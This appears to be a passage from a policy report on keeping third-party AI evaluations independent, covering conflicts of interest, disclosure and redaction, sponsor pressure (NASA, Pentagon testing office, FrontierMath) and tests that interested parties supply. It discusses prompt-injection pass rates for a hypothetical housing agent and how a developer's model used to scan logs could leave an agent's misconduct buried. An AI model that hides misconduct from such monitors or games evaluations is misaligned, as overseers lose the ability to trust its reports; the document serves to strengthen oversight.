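| Disclosure of conflicts | Ties that outsiders cannot see | Readers learn of a tie but not whether it changed anything |
| Recusal of shareholders | Personal loss if a bad report lowers the company's value | Loses many people who know the technology from working on it |
| Rotation | Familiarity, and reluctance to contradict one's own earlier reports | New staff have to learn the system again |
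| Cooling-off period | Gentle findings in the hope of a job | Limits careers and makes recruitment harder |
| Ban on selling advice | Fear of losing a second contract; judging one's own work | Lost income; the developer pays someone else to learn the problem |

Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of shares in her former employer and cannot yet sell them. If an unfavorable report on the company would lower the share price by 3%, she would lose $60,000 by writing it. Shares in a competitor could instead make her too harsh. Koivula and Tlaie point out that bonuses linked to a company's financial performance create the same problem.

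Proposals differ on whom to exclude for owning shares in the assessed company. Kalkar and colleagues, following earlier work by Stosz and colleagues, would recuse anyone who holds shares directly or whose immediate family does. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies this rule only to lead auditors and asks everyone else to disclose their holdings, because many experts in the field own such shares. The looser rule keeps more people available, but it could allow a junior tester with shares to decide which odd results to mention to the lead auditor.

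Disclosure works best when it is repeated. Before accepting a client, and every year afterwards, a US audit firm must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably seem to affect its independence, discuss the possible effects and confirm that it is independent. AEF-1, the standard of an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, also requires disclosure of conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If so, pending offers are probably the most serious omission because, unlike a past salary, an offer may still depend on what the report says.

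### Rotation and cooling-off in practice

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Under the act, the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over the work after five years. The act also sets a cooling-off period, which bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, finance chief or controller worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

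However, the company may keep the same audit firm for decades. The act replaces the individual who may have grown too comfortable, but the firm still wants to keep the client. The nuclear commission does not depend on any one plant for its income, so it needs to rotate inspectors only to keep them from becoming too familiar with a plant. An inspector may stay at one plant for up to seven years.

The Gujarat audit scheme went further than the American law by rotating whole firms, yet more than a quarter of audit readings still falsely showed compliance. Duflo and colleagues did not vary the rotation limit, so their experiment did not measure how much rotation helped, and reporting might have been worse without it. But false reporting can remain widespread under a strict rotation rule when lenient firms can win work from other plants.

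Rotating AI evaluators would probably help more once the developer no longer chose them. Four teams could rotate among four developers without additional staff, but each would take its knowledge of one developer's methods to a competitor. Where rotation is impractical, Charnock et al. suggest a less demanding measure, in which colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the team's findings.

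According to Charnock and colleagues, a cooling-off period makes evaluators less likely to soften a report in the hope of a job, and it protects the developer's secrets from competitors. If the rule exists only in a contract with the developer, the developer can enforce it when an evaluator leaves for a competitor and waive it when it wants to hire the evaluator. The public mainly needs protection from evaluators moving to the developer, so the evaluator's employer or a public body should also have the power to enforce the rule.

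### Selling advice

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud. A single case cannot prove that the fees were the reason, but they meant that Andersen stood to lose more than the audit fee if Enron dropped it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling the companies they audit certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations and management functions. Auditors may sell some services, including tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves in advance. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly forbid AI evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess.

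Besides limiting financial incentives, the ban keeps evaluators from judging their own work. Suppose the housing agent's evaluator finds that hidden instructions can trigger an approval, and the contractor then pays the evaluator to build a filter against them. At the next evaluation, the evaluator's staff would have to report on a filter they designed. They would have an incentive to pass it even if nobody offered them another contract.

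A ban has a drawback, because the people who found a fault often know best how to fix it. It should therefore allow an evaluator to explain its findings, recommend a remedy in the report and test the result. An evaluator that sells a general product, such as monitoring software, to many companies is a harder case. It could comply by refusing to sell to any company it assesses, but it would then lose a customer with each developer it assessed, and might begin to prefer sales to evaluations.

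### Shared circles and shared views

None of these rules would cover an evaluator and an AI company employee who trained together, attend the same conferences and agree about which dangers matter. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and the staff of leading AI companies (quoted by Kalkar and colleagues), and warn that similar schools of thought about AI risk could produce a "monoculture".

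*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples of people in the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve organizations who have had ties to other evaluators or to AI developers. A board member and former chief operating officer of METR was also a founding advisor at Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of Guidelight once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. These examples do not show that the ties changed any finding.

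Shared views probably influence the choice of questions most. A team that worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control might test the housing agent thoroughly for deception but never check whether it wrongly rejects applicants with poor English. The developer's staff, who have the same worries, would not notice the omission.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review is good evidence that an evaluator on friendly terms with a developer, and given access by it, can still reject its reasoning. But both organizations already considered the subject important, so the review is not evidence about what they might both overlook.

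Mixed teams are the most direct remedy. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the setting where a system will operate, and they cite a proposal to include disability advocates and people with disabilities in accessibility tests. For the housing agent, a caseworker and a tenants' adviser might think of failures that a machine-learning researcher would not. They would also have their own loyalties, so the report should still connect each conclusion to evidence that others can check. Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts of interest harder to identify than financial ones, and call for more research on detecting them.

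### Whether the field can afford strict exclusions

The main objection to strict independence rules is that too few people can do the work. People who have trained advanced models know where to look for failures, but most have worked for one of the companies that need evaluating. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket exclusion of anyone with earlier ties to a leading developer impractical and undesirable. A team with no such ties might need weeks to find a problem that a former employee would notice in a day, or might miss it altogether.

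They reply that evaluators can disclose most conflicts and manage them in proportion to the risk. To manage a conflict, a team needs somebody without it who can act. For example, a former employee might explain how the developer's monitoring works, while a colleague who never worked there decides whether it is adequate. If everybody on the team has the same tie, somebody with that tie still makes the judgment after the team discloses it.

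Strict rules also exclude fewer evaluators when people can end the conflict. An evaluator can decline a job offer and can often sell shares, but cannot undo five years at a laboratory. It seems reasonable to exclude people with current job offers, to bar shareholders from serving as lead assessors, and to rely on disclosure and a second reviewer for past employment. Shares that former employees cannot yet sell remain a problem. The small pool of evaluators is a good reason to give these former employees supporting roles for now, but not to let them lead.

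### How much to publish

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure. At the lowest, nobody outside learns that the evaluation took place. This protects secrets and may make developers more willing to invite evaluators, but it also lets a developer ignore a serious fault without facing public pressure. Weak evaluators also benefit, because nobody can compare their work with later events.

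A statement giving only an evaluation's purpose and dates is not much better. Readers may take participation as a sign of safety, and either party can use the statement as advertising. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini model by AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits. The method became public, but the findings went to Google in a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. The exercise was a useful trial of how to test a model privately, but gave the public no basis for judging Gemini's safety.

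A summary report adds the main findings, the access that evaluators received, the limits of the work and the recommendations. Because it is short, the parties can bargain over what to include. A developer might press to leave out a near miss because nobody was harmed, while an evaluator might use the short format to make a tentative finding sound firm. A detailed report also presents the methods and evidence, so readers can judge these choices. But it takes longer to prepare, and an evaluator seeking attention could include more about a weakness than the public needs.

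Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Kalkar and colleagues would publish only a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. The company and the oversight body would privately receive the full record, as would the relevant regulator or court when the company had to correct something. In the housing case, the contractor would learn how the model behaved inside its agent without seeing the laboratory's trade secrets. This arrangement protects confidential material well and ensures that somebody other than the developer holds the evidence. But outsiders would have to trust the oversight body, so a detailed report with narrow redactions is better where the evaluator can write one safely.

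### Corrections, redactions and the right to block

Developers should see a report before publication because evaluators make mistakes. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a limited time to identify factual errors, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. A developer could abuse the process by calling every unwelcome interpretation an error, or by revising its own documents until the criticism looked out of date. An evaluator could allow too little time for a proper check or ignore valid corrections.

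In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research (METR, 2026). The first assessed the report METR had originally received, and the second took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, and METR recommended that readers use the first version. Publishing both versions lets a developer improve its argument without erasing the first verdict, and it takes the evaluator little extra work.

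Redaction needs tighter limits than fact-checking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these terms, because almost any serious fault could lose a company customers. A contract should define it as information that a competitor could use, such as a training method.

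Readers also need to know whether the missing material matters. Charnock and colleagues ask the evaluator to state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. The evaluator can do so only if it has seen the full text, as METR had when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the redactions in the public version. An evaluator could misuse this statement to hint that a harmless deletion hides something terrible. The developer could not answer without revealing the deleted text, so an independent body with access to both versions should settle such disputes.

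Some developers may want an exit clause that would let them block publication of the findings altogether. Charnock and colleagues describe a version under which the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the evaluation. An exit clause could persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it would distort the published record. Suppose half of all reports are adverse, and developers block 80% of these but 5% of the favorable ones. Adverse reports would then make up about 17% of those published.

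The obligation to disclose the evaluation would restore some of the missing information. On the same assumptions, about 94% of blocked reports would be adverse, so an informed reader should treat a missing report as a warning. But few people will do this calculation, and a developer might have a legitimate reason to block a report, such as an unfixed security hole. A fixed delay would address such cases without giving the developer a permanent veto. An exit clause also tempts evaluators to be careless, because outsiders cannot examine the work behind a blocked report.

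### Safe harbor

Control over the report is of little use to an evaluator who can be sued for the testing behind it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access to them or receiving legal threats. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) reports that experts at an academic workshop in October 2024 called for legal and technical protections. In a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within an agreed scope, while a technical safe harbor protects the researcher's account from suspension.

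A developer can weaken the promise by defining its scope so narrowly that evaluators lose protection if they follow up a surprising result. Evaluators can also abuse the promise by copying trade secrets and claiming it was research. The agreement should therefore list the protected activities and what would end the protection. Charnock and colleagues also want it to state what happens if a court orders an evaluator to hand over material, and to preserve any whistleblowing rights.

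A contractual safe harbor binds only those who sign it, so in the housing example both the contractor and the laboratory would have to sign. Otherwise, the contractor could promise not to sue while the laboratory suspended the evaluator's account for attacking its model. Employees who speak to evaluators also need protection, because they will tell evaluators less if they fear dismissal. According to a CNBC story reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

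### Escalation

Some findings cannot wait for a quarterly report. If the evaluator found that the housing agent was sending applicants' income records to strangers, somebody would have to stop the agent that day. Charnock and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with a senior safety employee who must answer for the company's response. Reporting to this employee is quick and easy to arrange, but the employee may play down bad news or lack the authority to act on it.

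The next step is the board or another oversight body, which can overrule managers, although its members may also worry about a delay. A developer could stall by insisting that the evaluator wait for each level to finish its review. An evaluator could abuse the process by threatening to go to the board over a trivial point or to win a dispute about access. The agreement should therefore define what counts as serious and give each level a deadline to respond.

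Charnock and colleagues would reserve escalation to a government body for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address. An official can compel action when a board will not, if the law allows it. But developers will soon become reluctant to show an evaluator more than they must if it reports too readily, and they have little reason to fix an expensive fault if it never reports. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to wait too long. The agreement should therefore require it to notify the authorities of the gravest findings, such as a continuing leak of personal data, by a fixed deadline.

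## When the program sponsor commissions the evaluation

A program sponsor may need a particular verdict even if it builds nothing itself. An agency that has to defend its budget needs a verdict of success, and a new minister who wants to end a predecessor's project one of failure. A sponsor that has promised an answer by a fixed date may care more about meeting the date than about the quality of the answer.

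Loyalty to a government sponsor may not protect an evaluator from politics, although writers on software checking have often treated the sponsor as the evaluator's protector. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, argue that an independent checking team is largely insulated from politics because it "owes allegiance only to the customer". In a government program, the customer is usually the sponsor, which has politics of its own. Such loyalty would not have protected an evaluator on a project Arthur and Nance mention for California's motor vehicle department, which was described in an industry survey as doomed, partly because of internal state politics.

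### Scope, schedule and pass mark

The housing agency could also shorten the schedule, in addition to narrowing the question. The National Academies chapter on Shuttle software advises more checking when changes are large and deadlines are critical, but notes that tight deadlines and budgets can pressure managers to cut that checking.

Suppose the agency will accept an agent if hidden instructions fool it in no more than 1% of attempts. One version of the agent is fooled 2% of the time, which is over the limit, and another 0.5% of the time, which is within it. The agency sets how many independent attempts the evaluator has time to make and how many failures the agent can have and still pass.

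| Test and pass mark | Chance that the unacceptable agent passes | Chance that the acceptable agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attempts, no failures allowed | 36% | 78% |
| 300 attempts, no failures allowed | 0.2% | 22% |
| 300 attempts, up to three failures allowed | 15% | 93% |

An agency that wants a pass can insist on a verdict within a week, which leaves time for only 50 attempts. "No failures allowed" will still sound strict to the public. An agency that wants to leave the contract can apply the same rule to 300 attempts and will probably reject even the acceptable agent. Both tactics can work even when the evaluator is honest. If the agency sees the results before it chooses the pass mark, it can pick one that gives the verdict it wants.

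Sponsors have a legitimate role in deciding how many wrongful approvals a state should tolerate, because the question is partly political and evaluators have no special authority to answer it. But a sponsor who also needs the program to pass has a conflict of interest in making that decision.

### NASA's flight software

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* accident in 1986, several inquiries called for more independent checking of the Shuttle's flight software. NASA hired a contractor, Intermetrics, to do it. By 1992 the Shuttle Program Office planned to end the work, arguing that the software and the process for updating it had matured, and that NASA might spend the money better elsewhere. The checking cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for developing and assuring the software.

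NASA's Office of Space Flight asked the National Research Council to review the plan, and the reviewers rejected it. Their report, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), concluded that the process was inadequate without independent verification and validation (IV&V). It also criticized how NASA had set up the work. The program office provided all the funding and direction for the IV&V team at Intermetrics, and a NASA control board decided which functions the team could investigate. The team concentrated on ascent and descent software, and looked at other parts only when the program identified a pressing issue.

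In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle *Endeavour* was trying to reach the Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated the rendezvous firings failed to produce an answer. The routine compared highly precise figures for position and velocity with less precise limits. NASA nearly abandoned the mission before engineers found a workaround. Because the routine counted as non-critical, the committee cited the failure as a reason to let the checking team examine some non-critical functions. It did not claim that a team with that freedom would certainly have found the error.

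The National Research Council committee recommended moving responsibility for independent verification and validation (IV&V) outside both the Shuttle program and the NASA centers that developed and operated the software. But it also called the existing work "valuable and effective" despite its limited resources, so a team under the sponsor's control can still be useful. The committee relied mostly on expert judgment. NASA had limited its scope by asking it to consider the need for IV&V and not the contractor's performance. IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected that the evidence did not justify the criticism of their own parts of the process. The Council replied that it had judged the process as a whole.

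NASA kept IV&V, and its current arrangement is much closer to what the committee wanted. According to NASA's *IV&V Organization*, the program's director reports to the chief of safety and mission assurance, not to the managers of the missions under review. NASA's software handbook, in *SWE-141*, requires IV&V for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion and for some smaller ones. The organization that performs IV&V must be technically, managerially and financially independent.

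Two provisions give some influence back to the sponsor. The head of the relevant mission directorate, which runs the missions, now chooses which additional projects need IV&V, a choice the safety chief used to make. When the IV&V program cannot afford to cover a qualifying project, the project must pay for the work itself or request a waiver, so a project manager short of money has a reason to argue that the check is unnecessary.

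Most of NASA IV&V's funding comes from outside the missions. In *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025), Beard reports that IV&V received $43.3 million in fiscal 2024, of which $39.2 million, or about 90%, came from an agency-wide account for safety and mission services. A mission manager who disliked a finding could not easily cut that money, but the White House could. Its fiscal 2026 request would have reduced the total to $13.8 million and the agency-wide part to $9.9 million, with the remaining support aimed at the Moon and Mars programs.

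Congress rejected most of the cuts proposed for NASA as a whole. SpacePolicyOnline's *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report* puts the agency's total at $24.438 billion, only $400 million less than the year before. The total does not show how much IV&V received, and NASA had not released the spending plan that would break it down as of April 20, 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). Funding an evaluator from a separate account protects it from the program it checks, but gives it little protection from whoever writes the budget for both.

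### The Pentagon's testing office

The US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. DOT&E does not build or buy the weapons, and it reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, so the general or admiral responsible for a weapon cannot stop an unfavorable report from reaching them.

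On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%. His memo cited "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office went from 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The memo also ended the office's contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that kept the department's raw test data.

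The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects a year later. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 authorized civilian posts by January 2026, a partial recovery. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributed to several factors. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to almost six just after them, then fell to about four in January. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors.

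Much of the detail comes from a letter to Hegseth from Democratic members of the armed services committees, which draws on GAO's audit (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). According to the letter, staff took on programs in unfamiliar fields and lost access to the central test data for about two months. The cuts also removed senior civilians whose rank had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs. Without staff of that rank, an evaluator may find it hard to get a meeting with those leaders, even if it has an excellent formal reporting line.

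Even before the cuts, the office oversaw few of the programs on one fast-track purchasing route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110. GAO was concerned that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational tests. If a route doesn't require an evaluation, a sponsor can avoid one by choosing that route, without having to influence the evaluator.

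GAO also credited the reorganization with streamlining some processes. Its main conclusion was that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings, though it did not identify a weapon that had done so. Such a case would take years to appear, and fewer tests would leave less evidence for recognizing it.

Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires, "especially the annual report," according to CBS News. DOT&E still published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, signed by an official performing the director's duties.

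By the end of July, however, the department had removed all the annual reports from public view, including those from earlier years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern has some basis, since combining many harmless facts can reveal a sensitive one. But the law already lets the office classify a report if it also gives Congress a version that can be distributed without restrictions. Removing old reports also does little about adversaries who have already copied them.

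Congress responded to the cuts by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. The letter's signatories say GAO's audit shows the department is not meeting this requirement. The requirement is a weak protection because the Secretary, who ordered the cuts, also makes the first estimate of how much is enough. A minimum number of staff or a fixed share of weapons spending would be cruder but much easier to enforce.

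### FrontierMath

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and also developed models that the benchmark would evaluate. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing this funding. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

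Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying for them. After complaints in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

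Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. Access to the answers can help a developer even if it doesn't train on them, because it can use them to see which settings work best on these problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's December figure is poor evidence of cheating, since OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and the problem sets differed. But in December, readers had only the figure that OpenAI, the benchmark's sponsor, had announced for its own model.

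Epoch's two main changes were to disclose its terms with OpenAI, which had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and to arrange to withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI. When Epoch released a harder set of 50 problems later in 2025, also funded by OpenAI, it disclosed the funding from the start and withheld 20 problems. OpenAI still had privileged access to most of the material, but outsiders could now take that into account.

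Comparing scores on withheld and shared problems can reveal a large advantage from having seen the answers, but not a small one. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both parts of the original set, its scores on the 50 withheld and 250 shared problems could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance alone. With 20 withheld and 30 shared problems, the difference could be up to about 25 points. It would be better for a sponsor that develops models to have no access to the problems, but it may then be less willing to pay for them.

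### Government AI institutes

Government evaluators avoid most of the commercial pressures because taxpayers fund them. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started with much less, up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2024.

Both institutes still depend on developers for early access to models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that allowed it to test major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, so the institute, like METR, could lose access after an unwelcome report.

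The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. This is a fair claim about commercial conflicts, but the institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day in February 2025 that the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 covered both investment in infrastructure and the sharing of technical information with the institute. A severe report on either company would be awkward for the department, even if nobody there mentioned this to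 the testers.

The American center's political aims are more explicit. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced "Safety" in its name with "Standards and Innovation". He made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to evaluate both American and foreign systems. He also asked it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which requires it to defend the interests of an industry it evaluates.

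In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The administration's AI plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the result suited CAISI's parent department, which promotes American exports. The result may well be correct, and CAISI described its methods. But a government with a stake in the result chose which models to compare and which tests to use, so a repeat by an evaluator in a third country would be more useful than another American one.

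Their national security role gives these institutes an advantage, because they can use classified knowledge of threats that a nonprofit would never see. It also gives them a reason to withhold findings even when no developer has asked them to. The AI Security Institute wrote that it was still working out how to disclose results with security implications, even to the developer concerned.

### Safeguards against the sponsor

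The evaluator's budget should come from outside the program. For the housing agent, the state legislature could pay through the state auditor, so the agency could not recover the fee by canceling the evaluation. The NASA and Pentagon cases suggest that outside funding is enough to protect an evaluator from a program manager, but not from the head of a department or a government. If the funding were committed for several years at a time, or a minimum were set in law, a hostile leader would at least have to act openly and wait.

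The parties should fix the pass mark before testing. The AI Security Institute does something similar in its own work. Its staff write and approve the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they receive the model, and it aims to define in advance which results would cross a threshold of concern. A sponsor's contract should also state the number of trials and the error rates that the pass mark implies, as in the table above, because a legislator can judge "a 36% chance of passing an unacceptable agent" more easily than "50 attempts, no failures". The sponsor could still change the pass mark later, but only with a dated explanation in the report.

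Fixed deadlines need similar treatment. The institute estimates that its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks from start to report, and its deepest assessments can take several weeks. An evaluator with ten days should therefore list the questions it could not address, and the sponsor should not describe the shorter test as a full evaluation.

The evaluator should also report to someone above the program manager, and preferably to a second body that that person cannot control. Reporting directly to the Secretary was little help to DOT&E when the Secretary ordered the cuts. Reporting to Congress was more useful, because a Senate committee asked for the GAO audit, without which the public would know much less about the cuts' effects. In the housing example, the evaluator could send its report to the agency's director and the state auditor on the same day.

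Finally, when the work begins, the sponsor should disclose publicly that it commissioned the evaluation. It should also publish the fee, the question, the pass mark and the deadline, as well as any access it has to test material and any right it has to delay the report. With such a disclosure, FrontierMath's contributors would have known whom they were working for, and readers of the o3 result would have known who had paid for the test. A body outside the sponsor's control should keep the disclosures and the finished reports, since a department that hosts its own evaluations can take them down.

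## The evaluator's own tests and tools, and proof of which system was tested

An evaluator with a secure budget, its own staff and the right to publish can still report a wrong result if an interested party supplied part of the test, or if the system tested differs from the one people will use.

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over a test's design. Content authority covers contributing tasks, data or languages, and framework authority covers deciding what counts as harm, how to score the answers and how to analyze the results. Kenya contributed tasks to the 2025 joint exercise, but the answers were scored with the lead institutes' instruments. Automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's limited authority may not have caused the errors, but the people best placed to notice them in Kiswahili did not control the grader.

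*Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has chosen. Few evaluators have the resources to build every tool themselves, so they need to know what errors each borrowed tool can introduce.

### The parts of a test that others may supply

| Part | Likely error if an interested party supplies it | What a separate version requires |
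|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The developer prepares for these questions, so the score exceeds the system's real ability | People who can write and check new questions, and a way to keep them secret |
| Harness | Retries or filters that the released product lacks improve the result | Engineers to build one, or planted failures to check a borrowed one |
| Elicitation advice | The advice leaves out the best methods, so the test understates a dangerous ability | Staff time and computing power to look for better methods |
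| Grader | The grader is lenient toward answers from its own model family | A grader from another family, checked against human verdicts |
| Computing platform | Its owner can read the questions, cut off the test or serve a different version | Machines that no interested party runs or, for a secret model, protected hardware |
| AI agents that analyze logs | Misconduct stays buried in the records | A model from another company, planted incidents and human reading of a random sample |

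Refusing all outside help would make some results worse. The laboratory in the housing example knows its model best, and an evaluator that ignores its advice may miss an ability that criminals later discover. But the laboratory has more reason to give good advice for a test of usefulness than for a test of danger. The evaluator can test the model with the laboratory's advice and again with its own methods, and report both scores.

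Owning large computers matters less than controlling whatever computing the test needs. Adan and colleagues describe a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, yet African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor analyzed the results. The IrokoBench team designed its own benchmark for African languages but used five separate short-term sources of computing, so it would probably have to arrange access again to test the next generation of models.

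Using AI agents to read logs can give evaluators false confidence. Suppose the evaluator of the housing agent has 5,000 transcripts and uses the laboratory's model to search them for misconduct. The model flags 40. The evaluator reads a random sample of 200 from the other 4,960 and finds nothing wrong. The evaluator can then say with 95% confidence only that misconduct occurs in at most about 1.5% of the unflagged transcripts, which could be as many as about 74. The laboratory may also be able to read the search requests and learn what the evaluator suspects.

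### Test questions that the developer has seen

Suppose hidden instructions fool the contractor's agent 2% of the time, and the housing agency's limit is 1%. The contractor has seen 60% of the test documents, though, and has blocked the attacks in them one by one. Only the other 40% can still fool the agent, so the evaluator measures a failure rate of 0.8% and passes the agent.

A developer can also gain from having questions that only resemble those in the test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers of proprietary models had much more access to the resulting data than developers of open models. It estimated that even limited additional Arena data could improve results on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, by up to 112% in relative terms, which would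 raise a score of 20% to about 42%.

112% is the top of the range, and relative gains look largest when the starting score is low. The study attributes the gains to adaptation to the Arena rather than general improvement in the models. A promise not to train on the test questions would not prevent such gains, because the developer can achieve them without seeing the questions.

### Blind data

An evaluator's questions may stay secret only until the first test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could save them. The evaluator must then write new questions for each round, run the model where the developer cannot read the input, or trust the developer's promise to delete the questions.

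In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched AI Technology Evaluation, a program that tests models on blind data. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, with a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. NIST hosts the tests as a neutral third party and publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty.

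This separates the work well because the developer neither writes the questions nor runs the test. A company that supplied both a dataset and a model would undo that separation, so NIST should not rank a company's models on data that company supplied. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but unclassified government material.

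The program is still very small. It began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events, and results from one model. None of these subjects bears directly on whether a model is dangerous, and developers take part voluntarily. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, meaning organizations that hide some or all of how they test. Outsiders cannot see whether such an evaluator's questions are ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. If the evaluator also sells training data to developers, outsiders cannot tell whether the test favors its customers.

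An evaluator can reduce these risks while keeping its questions secret during use. It can let a second evaluator inspect the questions in confidence, then publish them itself once it stops using them. Before testing, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the question file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Once the questions are public, readers can recompute the code and confirm that nobody replaced inconvenient questions.

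### Graders that favor their own family

Evaluators often use one language model to grade another's answers because human experts are slow and expensive. An early study using news summaries, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), linked models' preference for their own summaries to their ability to recognize them.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, not because the model is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared models' preferences with their accuracy and concluded that better models preferred their own answers more strongly mainly because those answers were better.

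Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the quality of answers from the bias of the models judging them. Nine models answered 596 prompts each, and three trained people rated every answer. After the researchers allowed for the human ratings, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored their own answers and those of related models too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The human ratings were an imperfect standard, because the raters agreed only weakly after correction for chance.

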